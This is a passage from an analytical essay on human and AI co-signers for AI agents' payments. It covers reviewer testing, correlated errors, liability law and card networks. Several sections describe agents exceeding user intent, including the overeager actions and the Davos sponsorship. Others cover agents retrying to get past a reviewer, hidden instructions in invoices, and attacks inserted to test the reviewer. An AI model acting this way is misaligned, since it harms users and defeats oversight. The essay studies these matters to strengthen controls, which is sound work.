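The two warning signs in Schrock's July draft are signatures that arrive almost as fast as anyone could make them and a reviewer who never refuses. Schrock recommends that companies reserve human approval for rare, high-risk actions and handle high-volume actions with thresholds, lists of permitted recipients and limits on how often payments can be made.

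Both signs need careful interpretation. A signature four seconds after the request arrived is strong evidence that nobody telephoned the supplier. But a reviewer who knows that response times are measured can open the request, wait a few minutes and then sign without checking it.

How much an absence of refusals reveals about a reviewer's attention depends on how often the reviewer should be refusing. The reviewer in the invented case should refuse about nine actions a day, so a week without any would be alarming. A reviewer who sees five new accounts a week, one in 500 of them fraudulent, should see a fraudulent one about once every two years. A year without a refusal would be normal for that reviewer, so it couldn't be used to tell whether they were reading anything.

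Tests with planted cases solve this problem. Schrock suggests drills in which the screen doesn't match the action, run with the approvers' general consent. The altered invoices suggested earlier would serve the same purpose, and a few would be enough. Suppose the company and its bank plant 20 over a year and require the co-signer to catch at least 15. A co-signer that catches 90% of bad invoices would pass about 99% of the time, while one that catches half would pass only about 2%. The planted cases have to look like real frauds, since a co-signer could learn to recognise crude ones.

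### How much a second signer helps

If each of two signers misses 10% of harmful actions, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that both will miss only 1%. That is correct only if their errors are independent. In general, if each misses a harmful action with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

When *ρ* is 0, the signers' misses are independent, and both miss the same action 1% of the time. When *ρ* is 1, they always miss the same actions, so the second signer catches none of the first one's mistakes. When *ρ* is 0.5, both miss the same action 5.5% of the time, so the second signer catches 45% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 90% when *ρ* is 0.

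The number of signers also affects how often good payments go through. The table compares three rules, assuming that each signer wrongly refuses 1% of good actions and is unreachable 1% of the time. The last two columns also assume that signers fail independently of one another.

| Rule | Harmful action approved, independent errors | Harmful action approved, correlation 0.5 | Good action refused | Too few signers available |
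|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signer | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 2-of-2 | 1% | 5.5% | 2% | 2% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The 6.4% depends on the assumption that a common cause, such as the same forged document, decides all three signers' answers half the time, and that their errors are otherwise independent.

If the signers' errors are independent, 2-of-2 lets through about a third as many harmful actions as 2-of-3. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the two rules let through much closer numbers. Under 2-of-2, at least one of the required signers would be unreachable for about 174 hours a year, while under 2-of-3, too few signers would be reachable for less than three hours a year. A company choosing on these numbers would often prefer 2-of-3, but that rule gives an outside co-signer a veto only if it specifically requires that co-signer's signature.

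These figures also assume that two approvals outweigh a refusal. If one refusal ends the request, as in Kumaresan's draft, and all three signers answer with independent errors, only 0.1% of harmful actions get through, but about 3% of good ones are refused.

Because the correlation between signers' errors matters so much, giving the second signer a different source of information usually helps more than adding a third signer. The Bybit theft was the extreme case, with a correlation close to 1.

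### AI as the reviewer

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and the rate at which it blocked them stayed flat however long the session was.

Anthropic's reviewer did less well on harder cases. In the earlier article, Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The reviewer has a fast first stage that answers yes or no and tends to block, and a slower second stage that reasons through whatever the first stage flags.

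| | Good actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The sample has only 52 cases, so the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic acknowledges that switching to the automatic reviewer would arguably be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. Both articles still recommend human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

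In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. An AI co-signer could similarly misread a director's message to "settle the March invoices" as authorising a payment to an account nobody has seen before.

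Choosing what an AI reviewer should read is also hard. In Anthropic's design, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it read. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and instructions hidden in a file can't reach the reviewer directly. A payment co-signer would struggle to work this way, because the invoice is both its main evidence and the most likely place for a hidden instruction. Having a simple program extract the amount and account number may partly solve this, because the AI reviewer then wouldn't need to read the rest of the invoice.

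Criminals will also look for weaknesses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and the reviewer's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

Repeated attempts increase the chance that a bad request gets approved. Claude Code's agent can try another approach after a refusal, until it reaches three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting past the reviewer, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27% over three attempts and 88% over 20. A co-signer should therefore treat a reworded request to pay the same account as part of the same case, and show the reviewer the earlier refusal.

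### A person behind the AI reviewer

An AI reviewer could also choose which actions a person checks. At Anthropic's two-stage rates, it would flag about 8 harmful actions and 40 good ones out of the 10,000. A person could check those 48 in under two and a half hours. If the person judged 90% of the harmful ones and 99% of the good ones correctly, the pair would stop about 7.5 harmful actions and almost no good ones. With the first stage alone, the person would spend 43 hours checking about 860 actions, and the pair would stop about 8.4 harmful actions. These rates come from programming, so the numbers only illustrate the trade-off.

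When a person reviews only the payments the AI rejects, a payment is blocked only if both object. The person can approve good payments that the AI rejected but can't catch fraud that it approved. A 2-of-2 rule requires both to approve every payment, which stops more fraud but also more good payments. The company would do better to use this rule for new accounts, where an error is expensive.

A second approval, even an independent one, adds little if the person giving it rarely notices anything. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic reviewer blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. Adding the testers would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Both missed the remaining 110, or 10.4% of the total. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 9.5%, so the correlation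 between their errors was low, at about 0.09.

### Errors that AI models share

Two AI reviewers may miss the same things, though they would be cheap to run and might both stay attentive all day. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public set of test results, 71 on another, and 20 on a task involving job applicants' résumés. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often.

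Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. On one of the test sets, a model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, both got about 22% of the questions wrong, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A company paying for both as co-signers would get little independent checking from the second.

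In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), an older study, shows the same pattern across a larger group of models. All 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. Each question had nine wrong answers. If the models had chosen among them at random, about 23% would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. The models may have agreed on some questions because they were right and the answer key was wrong, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

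Researchers are still working on the problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper whose title, *Nine judges, two effective votes*, gives a sense of its scale. By the usual statistical formula, nine equally correlated judges are worth two independent ones when the correlation is about 0.44, close to the 0.5 in the example above.

These studies all concern test questions, résumés or judgements of text, so they can't tell us how correlated two AI reviewers' errors would be on payment fraud. The first two also used models that are now well out of date. The studies are still a good reason not to multiply two reviewers' miss rates together to estimate how often both will miss the same fraud. A company can measure that directly by giving both reviewers the same 100 altered invoices and counting how many both approve.

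The two reviewers could also work from different information. One might read the invoice and related messages, while the other sees only the account number, the bank's record of who owns it and the company's payment history. Even if both use the same model, a forged letterhead can mislead only the one that reads the invoice.

### Fixed rules at machine speed

Stock markets already have outside reviewers that work fast enough for software. In the United States, traders who aren't members of an exchange reach it through a broker's connection. Some brokers used to let fast-trading clients send orders under the broker's name without any checks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this practice with its market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in 2010.

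Under the rule, a broker must have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would:

- take the client past a credit limit, or the broker past a capital limit, set in advance;
- fall outside set bounds on price or size;
- appear to duplicate an earlier order;
- break a regulation that applies before the order goes in, such as a trading restriction on that client.

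The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, with a narrow exception for clients that are themselves brokers. It must review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The client can't switch them off, and the SEC can penalise a broker whose checks are inadequate. This arrangement is close to independent co-signing, and the veto takes a tiny fraction of a second.

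The broker's software can work this fast because it runs only checks with numerical or yes-or-no answers. It can detect that an order is 100 times the client's usual size, but it doesn't assess whether the trade is sensible. The rule leaves brokers to set reasonable limits for their own business, so a careless broker can have every control on the list and still set the limits too high to stop anything.

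Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, received the first penalty under the rule. In the summer of 2012, Knight was updating the software on eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician didn't copy the new program to one of them. On 1 August, a signal meant for the new program activated an old function on that server, which kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled them.

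According to the SEC's order of October 2013, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders. The trades involved over 397 million shares, and Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. At that rate, Knight would have lost about $30 million during a three-minute human review.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new program from the other seven servers, which made things worse because the old function then ran on those too.

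Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to any automatic control that could stop the orders. Its staff relied mainly on watching positions after the trades had happened. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls.

The orders came from Knight's own system, so the firm that made the mistake was also responsible for blocking it. The case is therefore a reason a company might want an outside reviewer, not an example of one failing. An outside broker with a working limit would have stopped the orders whatever was happening on Knight's servers.

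The Knight Capital case also shows why checking each action isn't enough. Most of Knight's orders would have looked ordinary one at a time, and the damage came from the total. For an AI agent with access to a bank account, the equivalent protection is an hourly limit on total payments that the bank enforces automatically. Once the agent reaches the limit, payments should stop until someone who understands the cause allows them to restart. If the agent could restart them itself, the limit would only slow the losses.

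A limit of that kind wouldn't stop the $240,000 payment, because it is a single order of plausible size. But a fixed rule can instantly detect that the company has never paid this account, and hold the money while a person takes half an hour to phone the supplier.

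## Who pays when a co-signed action causes harm

Suppose the co-signer does phone the supplier, but uses a number printed on the forged invoice. The fraudster answers and confirms the account. The co-signer signs, and the bank sends the $240,000. The fraudster empties the account the same afternoon, and the real supplier still expects to be paid.

The company bears the loss first, because the money left its account. It can recover money only if a contract or a court makes the agent's developer, the co-signer or the bank pay. The bank will probably argue that the order arrived with the right credentials and signatures. Card networks have detailed rules for allocating such losses, but nobody has written any for the co-signer of a bank transfer, so courts in the United States and Europe would have to apply older law.

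### The company's responsibility for its agent

In the US, a company usually can't escape a deal by saying its software agreed to it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

California's AB 316 also bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025). GovBuddy's *AB 316* shows that the law leaves other defences open, including evidence that another party shares the fault. The company using the agent and the co-signer could therefore still blame each other.

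Who pays is less settled when an agent goes beyond its instructions. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client normally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. On that view, the loss should fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent commit money without a spending cap or a confirmation step, unless the user knowingly granted that power.

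This is a proposal about how courts should reason, and Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested it against actual judgments. It also offers little help to the company with the $240,000 invoice, which deployed the agent itself and chose to connect it to a bank account.

The company probably still owes the supplier, too, because paying a thief doesn't normally cancel a debt. US courts make exceptions. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a car dealer had sent about $736,000 to a criminal who had hacked the seller's email, and a federal appeals court ordered a trial on whose carelessness had contributed to the loss. In a dispute like that, the company could use the co-signature as evidence that it had taken care.

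The EU has no common rule on an operator's fault, so national law decides when an operator is at fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The developer's responsibility for the product

Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful. American courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product. That question hardly matters for the $240,000 loss, because most states keep purely financial losses out of product liability and leave them to contract. The company's claim against the developer depends on their agreement, which may limit damages to the fees the company has paid.

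The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and AI systems that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and manufacturers can't contract out of it. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of private data, so a company that has paid the wrong account can't recover its money under the directive.

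The result would be different if an agent had changed the settings on a home heating system and injured a resident. The resident could claim against the developer without proving carelessness. A bad co-signature wouldn't reduce that claim, because under the directive a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't lower what the manufacturer owes the injured person. An American court might well divide the blame between the developer and the co-signer.

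### The co-signer's contract with the company

The company's best claim is probably against the co-signer, for breach of contract. If the contract required the co-signer to call a number that was on file before the invoice arrived, calling the number on the invoice was a clear breach. If it required only "reasonable steps", each side would hire an expert to testify on whether that call was reasonable.

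Someone who wins a suit against a co-signer may not recover much, because a co-signer that charges $300 a review will want to limit its liability, perhaps to the fee itself. American courts generally enforce such limits between businesses, though many won't in cases of gross negligence. German courts are stricter about standard-form terms, even between companies.

If the payment was a bribe, the company may have no claim at all. Under the doctrine of *in pari delicto*, courts won't help one wrongdoer recover from another. New York's highest court applied it in *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010) to block claims brought against outside professionals on behalf of companies whose managers had committed fraud. New Jersey courts have been more willing to let such claims proceed. Eckstein and Shapira report that outside compliance firms rarely face litigation, even after huge failures, because several legal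 doctrines combine to stop claims early. They also observe that the insiders who hire these firms don't necessarily want effective scrutiny.

### Claims from outside the contract

The unpaid supplier might sue the co-signer for negligent misrepresentation. In the US, as Yao summarises the rule, the claim requires false information supplied in the course of business for another's guidance, a lack of reasonable care, justifiable reliance and a resulting loss. The supplier has suffered a loss, but it can't have relied on the co-signature because it never saw it. The bank did rely on it but hasn't lost anything.

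A claim for ordinary negligence would also be difficult, because California's courts are reluctant to protect outsiders from financial loss. The *Summit* decision on escrow showed this reluctance, and in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992) the state's Supreme Court limited auditors' liability for ordinary negligence to their clients.

The position is different when someone is physically injured. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a woman slipped in a pair of shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. A California appeal court allowed her to sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, although the publisher had neither made nor sold the shoes. A firm that co-signs changes to hospital equipment is therefore much more exposed to claims from outsiders than one that co-signs payments.

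In Europe, liability varies by country. French law has a general rule that anyone whose fault causes damage must compensate for it, including financial damage. German law usually lets outsiders recover purely financial losses only in narrower cases, such as when the defendant broke a law meant to protect them. The longest legal test of an outside approver's liability went through both French and German courts, in a case about physical harm.

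### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made breast implants. European law required an independent firm, called a "notified body", to assess PIP before it could sell them. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. TÜV approved PIP's quality system and design file and made eight announced visits to its premises between 1998 and 2008. It never inspected PIP's business records or had any implants tested.

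PIP had been filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants. A court sent PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison for fraud. He had told police that staff hid the evidence before TÜV's visits. With PIP bankrupt, many of the women sued TÜV, which said that PIP had deceived it too.

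One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim, and the Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law had required TÜV to do.

In February 2017, the EU court ruled in *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national law to decide when a careless one must compensate them. Schmitt lost in Germany that June because she had not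 shown that TÜV had ignored any such evidence. In 2020, the German court made clear in another woman's case that patients could in principle sue a notified body, and sent the case back to a lower court.

French courts went back and forth:

- In November 2013, the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable to implant distributors and more than 1,600 women, and ordered it to pay each woman €3,000 while experts assessed her full loss.
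- In July 2015, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this and found that TÜV had met its obligations.
- In January 2017, in a separate case, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay about €60 million in provisional compensation to some 20,000 women.
- In October 2018, France's highest civil court overturned the 2015 decision and sent that case to the Paris appeal court.
- In May 2021, the Paris court found that TÜV had been negligent.

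Disputes over which women could recover, and how much, continued after that. The Paris decision came eleven years after the discovery of the fraud.

A co-signer would be more exposed to liability than TÜV in one respect, because it approves each payment. TÜV approved a factory's system and could say that it had never examined a particular implant. The EU court's standard would still suit a co-signer fairly well. The co-signer could do its agreed checks routinely and look further when something seemed wrong, much as Arizona expects escrow agents to do. The EU also changed the routine for notified bodies, which must now visit each manufacturer's site unannounced at least once every five years.

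### When gatekeeper liability works

The women sued TÜV because it could have stopped PIP by refusing its approval. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, named this kind of liability and asked when the law should impose it on people who neither commit the misconduct nor chiefly benefit from it. He set out four conditions, and co-signers meet them unevenly:

| Condition | Payment to a fraudster | Bribe |
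|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalties don't deter serious misconduct | Usually met: the fraudster may be abroad and untraceable | Partly met: the company can be fined, but only if someone finds out |
| Gatekeepers lack enough private incentive to stop it | Often not met: the company wants a careful co-signer and can negotiate for one | Met: the company may prefer a careless one |
| Gatekeepers can and will stop it, whatever the wrongdoer prefers | Met if the bank refuses unsigned orders | Doubtful: the company can use another bank or find another co-signer |
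| Legal rules can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost | Met: a phone call often suffices | Doubtful: the evidence is expensive to get and easy to fake |

For a misdirected payment, the second condition suggests leaving liability to the contract. Stephen Choi's *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers* similarly argues that in other markets, contracts alone often give certifiers enough reason to screen carefully, though markets can fail. The law has a better reason to intervene when the harm is a bribe, but the co-signer is less able to screen for it.

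Closing the other routes would help with the third condition, and a duty to report might help too. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) describes a proposal, modelled on money-laundering rules, that would require gatekeepers to tell regulators when they suspect a client of wrongdoing. Gatekeepers would have no further duty to disrupt the wrongdoing, and existing liability would stay in place. A co-signer with that duty to report would need an exception to its promise of confidentiality.

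### How a liability cap affects the review

Whether a co-signer reviews requests depends on how much it would have to pay for a mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that 0.5% of requests are harmful and that each of these causes $1,000,000 of harm if approved. Reviewing a request costs $200, and review stops 90% of harmful requests. The co-signer charges $300 per request.

From everyone's point of view, the review is plainly worth doing. It prevents an average of $4,500 in harm (0.5% × 90% × $1,000,000) for $200. The co-signer, however, counts only what it would have to pay itself:

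| Liability for each harmful approval | Average cost per request without review | Average cost per request with review | What pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300, the fee | $1.50 | $200.15 | Sign without looking |
| $44,444 | $222.22 | $222.22 | No difference |
| $200,000 | $1,000 | $300 | Review, and break even |
| $1,000,000, the full harm | $5,000 | $700 | Review, but lose $400 |

If the contract caps liability at the $300 fee, a $200 review reduces the co-signer's expected liability by only $1.35, so the co-signer won't do one. A review has a 0.45% chance of stopping a harmful request, so it saves the co-signer money only if the cap is above about $44,444 ($200 / 0.45%), almost 150 times the fee.

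Under full liability, even a careful co-signer expects to pay $500 per request for the frauds it misses, on top of $200 for the review, so it must charge at least $700 or decline the work. With a $300 fee, its liability per missed fraud must be at least $44,444 to give it a financial reason to review requests, and at most $200,000 to keep it from losing money.

These figures leave out reputation, which could make a co-signer careful even with a low cap. In *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (2004), Partnoy doubts that reputation is enough, because a gatekeeper may rationally use up its good name when it would gain more than it loses. This seems even easier for co-signers, because clients can't yet compare how many frauds each one has caught.

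### A multiple of fees or a share of the harm

Partnoy was replying to John Coffee, another American law professor. Both wanted strict liability for gatekeepers such as accounting firms, with a limit so that one disaster wouldn't destroy the firm. Coffee proposed limiting it to a multiple, perhaps ten, of the highest annual revenue the gatekeeper had recently received from the client. *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers*, by Partnoy, had proposed that the gatekeeper pay a percentage of the client's damages. The gatekeeper would negotiate and disclose the percentage, subject to a legal minimum such as 1 to 5 percent.

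Partnoy objected that a limit based on revenue ignores the size of the fraud, so gatekeepers would take too much care over small frauds and too little over large ones. If a gatekeeper charged a client more because it suspected fraud, the extra revenue would also raise the gatekeeper's liability.

In the co-signing example, Coffee's limit would make the co-signer's care depend on how many requests the client sent. If a client sent 100 requests a year and paid $30,000, the limit would be $300,000, well above the $44,444 needed to give the co-signer a reason to review them. The limit would fall to $30,000 for a client that sent ten requests and paid $3,000, and the co-signer would have no reason to review those.

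Partnoy's percentage avoids this, but it has to be high enough for smaller losses too. A 10 percent share of $1,000,000 is $100,000, which is in the workable range. The same share of a $240,000 payment is $24,000. At that share, the co-signer would skip a $200 review that prevents $1,080 of harm on average, because the review would save it only $108. It would need a share of about 19 percent for the review to pay off. Any share below 100 percent leaves some worthwhile reviews undone.

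Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, describes another danger, that more liability raises fees and higher fees may drive away only the law-abiding clients, because wrongdoers expect to gain enough to pay them. Suppose the fee rises to $700 and half of the good requests disappear. The harmful share then rises from 0.5% to about 1%, and a careful co-signer's cost rises to about $1,195, which could drive out more of the honest clients. Hamdani weighs this danger against the better monitoring that liability encourages.

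His warning applies mainly to clients that intend harm, such as a company paying bribes. A company whose agent has fallen for a forged invoice is a victim and has no special reason to accept a high fee.

### Strict liability or negligence

Partnoy and Coffee preferred strict liability partly because deciding whether an accountant was careful is expensive. Under a negligence rule, the co-signer would pay only if it had failed to take reasonable care. If courts judged this perfectly, a careful co-signer would owe nothing for the frauds it missed. It would pay only for the $200 review, which the $300 fee would cover. The victims would bear the remaining $500 per request on average.

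Courts make mistakes, and many victims never sue. A careless co-signer causes an expected $5,000 of harm per request, so reviewing requests still saves it money if it would otherwise have to compensate for more than about one in 25 of its harmful approvals. That is a small share, but co-signers might compensate for even less if they are sued as rarely as the compliance firms that Eckstein and Shapira studied.

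Negligence seems a better rule than strict liability for simple payment checks. A dispute about an audit can involve thousands of accounting judgements, but a co-signer either called the number on file or didn't, and a telephone record can help to show which. Strict liability may suit fully automated co-signers better, since their operators can calculate the miss rate and account for it in the price, and reasonable care is hard to define for a program.

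Under either rule, the company shouldn't be able to reimburse the co-signer for damages paid to outsiders. Partnoy notes that companies selling shares generally indemnify their investment banks, which therefore rarely pay damages for securities fraud. A co-signer indemnified by the company in the same way would have little to fear from approving a bribe.

### When two signers share the blame

A second signature may make both signers less careful, because the controller expects the outsider to check the action and the outsider assumes the controller already has. *Multiple Gatekeepers* points out that writers on liability had mostly considered a single gatekeeper, though business deals usually involve several who depend on one another.

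Using the figures above, suppose two signers split the $1,000,000 equally whenever a harmful request gets through, and one of them already reviews every request. If their errors are independent, a second $200 review prevents another $450 of harm on average. The second signer's half of that is $225, so it gains only $25 by reviewing. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second review prevents only $225 of harm. The second signer's half is then $112.50, which is less than the cost of the review, so it signs without reviewing, even though the review would have prevented more harm than it cost.

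Under joint liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from either signer, and so still gets paid if one of them goes bankrupt. This doesn't remove the temptation, because the signer who pays can usually recover part of the money from the other. The EU's new product directive makes businesses jointly liable when they are liable for the same damage, while many American states have restricted joint liability and make each defendant pay only its own share.

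The temptation to skip a check largely disappears if a signer who does so has to pay the whole loss. If the second signer skipped its check, it would then expect to pay $500 per request for frauds the first one missed, far more than the $200 cost of checking. This rule requires a record of who was supposed to check what. Receipts in Schrock's format prove who signed which payment, but not what either signer did beforehand. The contract could assign the phone call to the co-signer and the purchase order check to the controller, and each could add evidence of its check to its receipt.

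Whoever keeps the records may also be a defendant. Yao suggests that courts should hold missing or self-serving logs against the party that controlled them. But even good records may not settle a dispute, as the one between WazirX and Liminal showed.

### Bonds and insurance

A judgment against a co-signer is worth little if the co-signer has no money. A bond like the one California's escrow agents must post partly solves this problem. The bond's guarantor can recover from the co-signer what it pays out, so the co-signer still has a reason to be careful.

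The earlier figures give a rough idea of how large a bond is needed. A co-signer that carefully reviews 1,000 requests a year would miss one harmful request every two years on average. If its misses are independent, a $1,000,000 bond would cover all claims in about 91% of years, and a $2,000,000 bond in about 98.6%. If a fault in the reviewing software let through ten frauds in a week, neither bond would be enough.

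Insurance spreads the cost over many co-signers, but the insurer normally can't reclaim the money from a co-signer that was merely careless. If the co-signer pays only the first $10,000 of each claim and its premium stays the same whatever it does, its exposure is below the $44,444 threshold and it has no incentive to review requests. If it pays the first $50,000, reviewing is just worthwhile. The insurer then covers the other $950,000, which costs an average of $475 per request, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. Insurance therefore doesn't reduce the cost of co-signing below $700 a request, but it replaces a rare, ruinous bill with regular premiums.

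Insurers could also reward care with lower premiums, which Yao proposes for systems that have confirmation steps and reliable logs. When setting the premium for a co-signer, an insurer could use the results of tests with planted invoices.

PIP's liability insurance covered only women who had their operations in France. A woman who received her implants in Germany challenged this limit, but in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that the general ban on discrimination by nationality didn't apply to it. A law that makes co-signers carry insurance would therefore have to specify which victims the insurance must cover and for how much.

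### What current law gives a co-signer

None of the recent laws mentions co-signers of AI agents' actions, but some could affect them. Under the EU's new product liability directive, the maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the whole product. A component can be a digital service that the product needs in order to work, so an automated co-signer built into an agent might count as one. A firm whose staff review payments probably wouldn't, because it provides an ordinary service. No court has decided either point.

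California's AB 316 imposes no duties on a co-signer and gives it no protection. But a co-signer that uses an AI reviewer has "used" AI, so if someone sues it in California, it can't argue in its defense that the reviewer approved the payment autonomously.

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) is a bill on consumers' AI agents. Its official record shows that Senator Mark Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July and that it went to the commerce committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

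The bill would let people send AI agents of their choice to large online platforms. The agents would have duties of care and loyalty to their users, and their providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority.

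The nearest thing to a co-signer in the U.S. Senate discussion draft from June is an independent certification body. It would assess agents periodically but couldn't veto individual actions. No single agent provider or large platform could control it or supply most of its revenue. Its certificate would create a presumption that the agent complies with its duties, which would protect the agent's provider but not the certifier.

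The draft also bars an agent from passing its authority to another firm without the user's specific permission, and the other firm would then take on the agent's duties. A co-signer that can only refuse probably doesn't receive any authority in this sense, but one that can change the amount or pick another account might.

Yao's proposed standard for agents has no rule for outside co-signers either. It would require the agent to describe any high-risk action and get the user's confirmation before acting, so that the action becomes part of the user's own plan. A co-signer's signature alone wouldn't achieve that, so a developer that relied on it instead of the user's confirmation could still be liable for the $240,000.

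## How payment networks price approval and allocate losses

A card payment already needs an outside party's approval, and the card networks have rules on who pays if that party approves a fraud. Suppose the company's agent buys a $1,200 printer online with the company's card. The parties are:

- the cardholder, here the company;
- the merchant, which sells the printer;
- the merchant's bank, which collects the money for the merchant;
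- the network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which carries messages between the banks and writes the rules;
- the issuing bank, which gave the company its card.

The payment then goes through these steps:

1. The agent enters the card details on the merchant's website.
2. The merchant's bank sends a request through the network to the issuing bank, with the card number, the amount, and the merchant's name and type of business.
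3. The issuing bank's software checks the card, the available credit and the signs of fraud. It approves or declines, usually within a second or two. Approval reserves the money but doesn't move it.
4. The merchant ships the printer and submits the charge. The banks settle, usually within a few days, and the merchant receives the price minus fees.
5. If the company objects later, the issuing bank may be able to take the money back through a chargeback.

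The issuing bank is the co-signer. The merchant doesn't control the bank, each approval covers one amount at one merchant, and the bank bears some of the losses from fraud. A merchant that goes ahead without approval does so at its own risk.

But the bank usually sees that $1,200 is going to an electronics shop, not which printer the agent chose, so it is much better at noticing a stolen card than a bad purchase.

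### What the issuing bank earns

The merchant pays a fee for the approval, and most of it goes to the bank that issued the card. The EU caps the issuing bank's share at 0.2% of the price for consumer debit cards and 0.3% for consumer credit cards. American credit cards often cost merchants around 2%. The Federal Reserve's 2011 rule capped the issuing bank's share for large American banks' debit cards at 21 cents plus 0.05% of the price, and included the 0.05% to cover part of the banks' fraud losses.

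The bank earns this fee only if it approves. Suppose it receives 2% of a $100 payment and loses the $100 if the payment is fraudulent. Approving then makes money on average if fewer than about one in 51 such payments are fraudulent. With a 0.3% fee, the limit is about one in 334. Real limits are stricter because the bank also pays for customer rewards and running costs. If the merchant bears the loss instead, the bank can profit from approving much riskier payments, so the fee alone doesn't determine how careful it is.

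A percentage fee could suit the co-signer of the $240,000 payment better than a flat one. Under the invented figures used earlier (0.5% of requests harmful, 90% of those caught, $200 a review), a co-signer that accepted full liability for the payment would expect to pay $120 for missed fraud. With the review, its total expected cost would be $320, or about 0.13% of the payment. However, a single missed fraud would use up the fees from 750 such payments. A card bank avoids this problem by spreading small losses over millions of payments.

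### How much fraud gets through

The European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority put fraud at 0.031% of the value of card payments in the first half of 2023, or about 3 cents per €100. For bank transfers, the figure was 0.001%. The total for transfers includes huge routine payments between businesses, so the low rate doesn't show that a transfer to a new account is safe.

The Federal Reserve's figure for losses on debit cards issued by large American banks in 2021 was higher, at about 17.5 cents per $100. Merchants bore roughly half of those losses and the issuing banks about a third.

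These figures don't include legitimate payments that banks wrongly declined. Such errors are hard to count because merchants often can't tell whether a declined customer who gave up was honest or a thief. Agents may make wrongful declines more common. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, points out that retailers tuned their defences to stop automated checkout and now have to distinguish wanted bots from unwanted ones.

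### How a chargeback works

Card networks can tolerate this much error partly because the loss on each payment is limited, by the price and by the card's credit limit. They can also reverse many payments:

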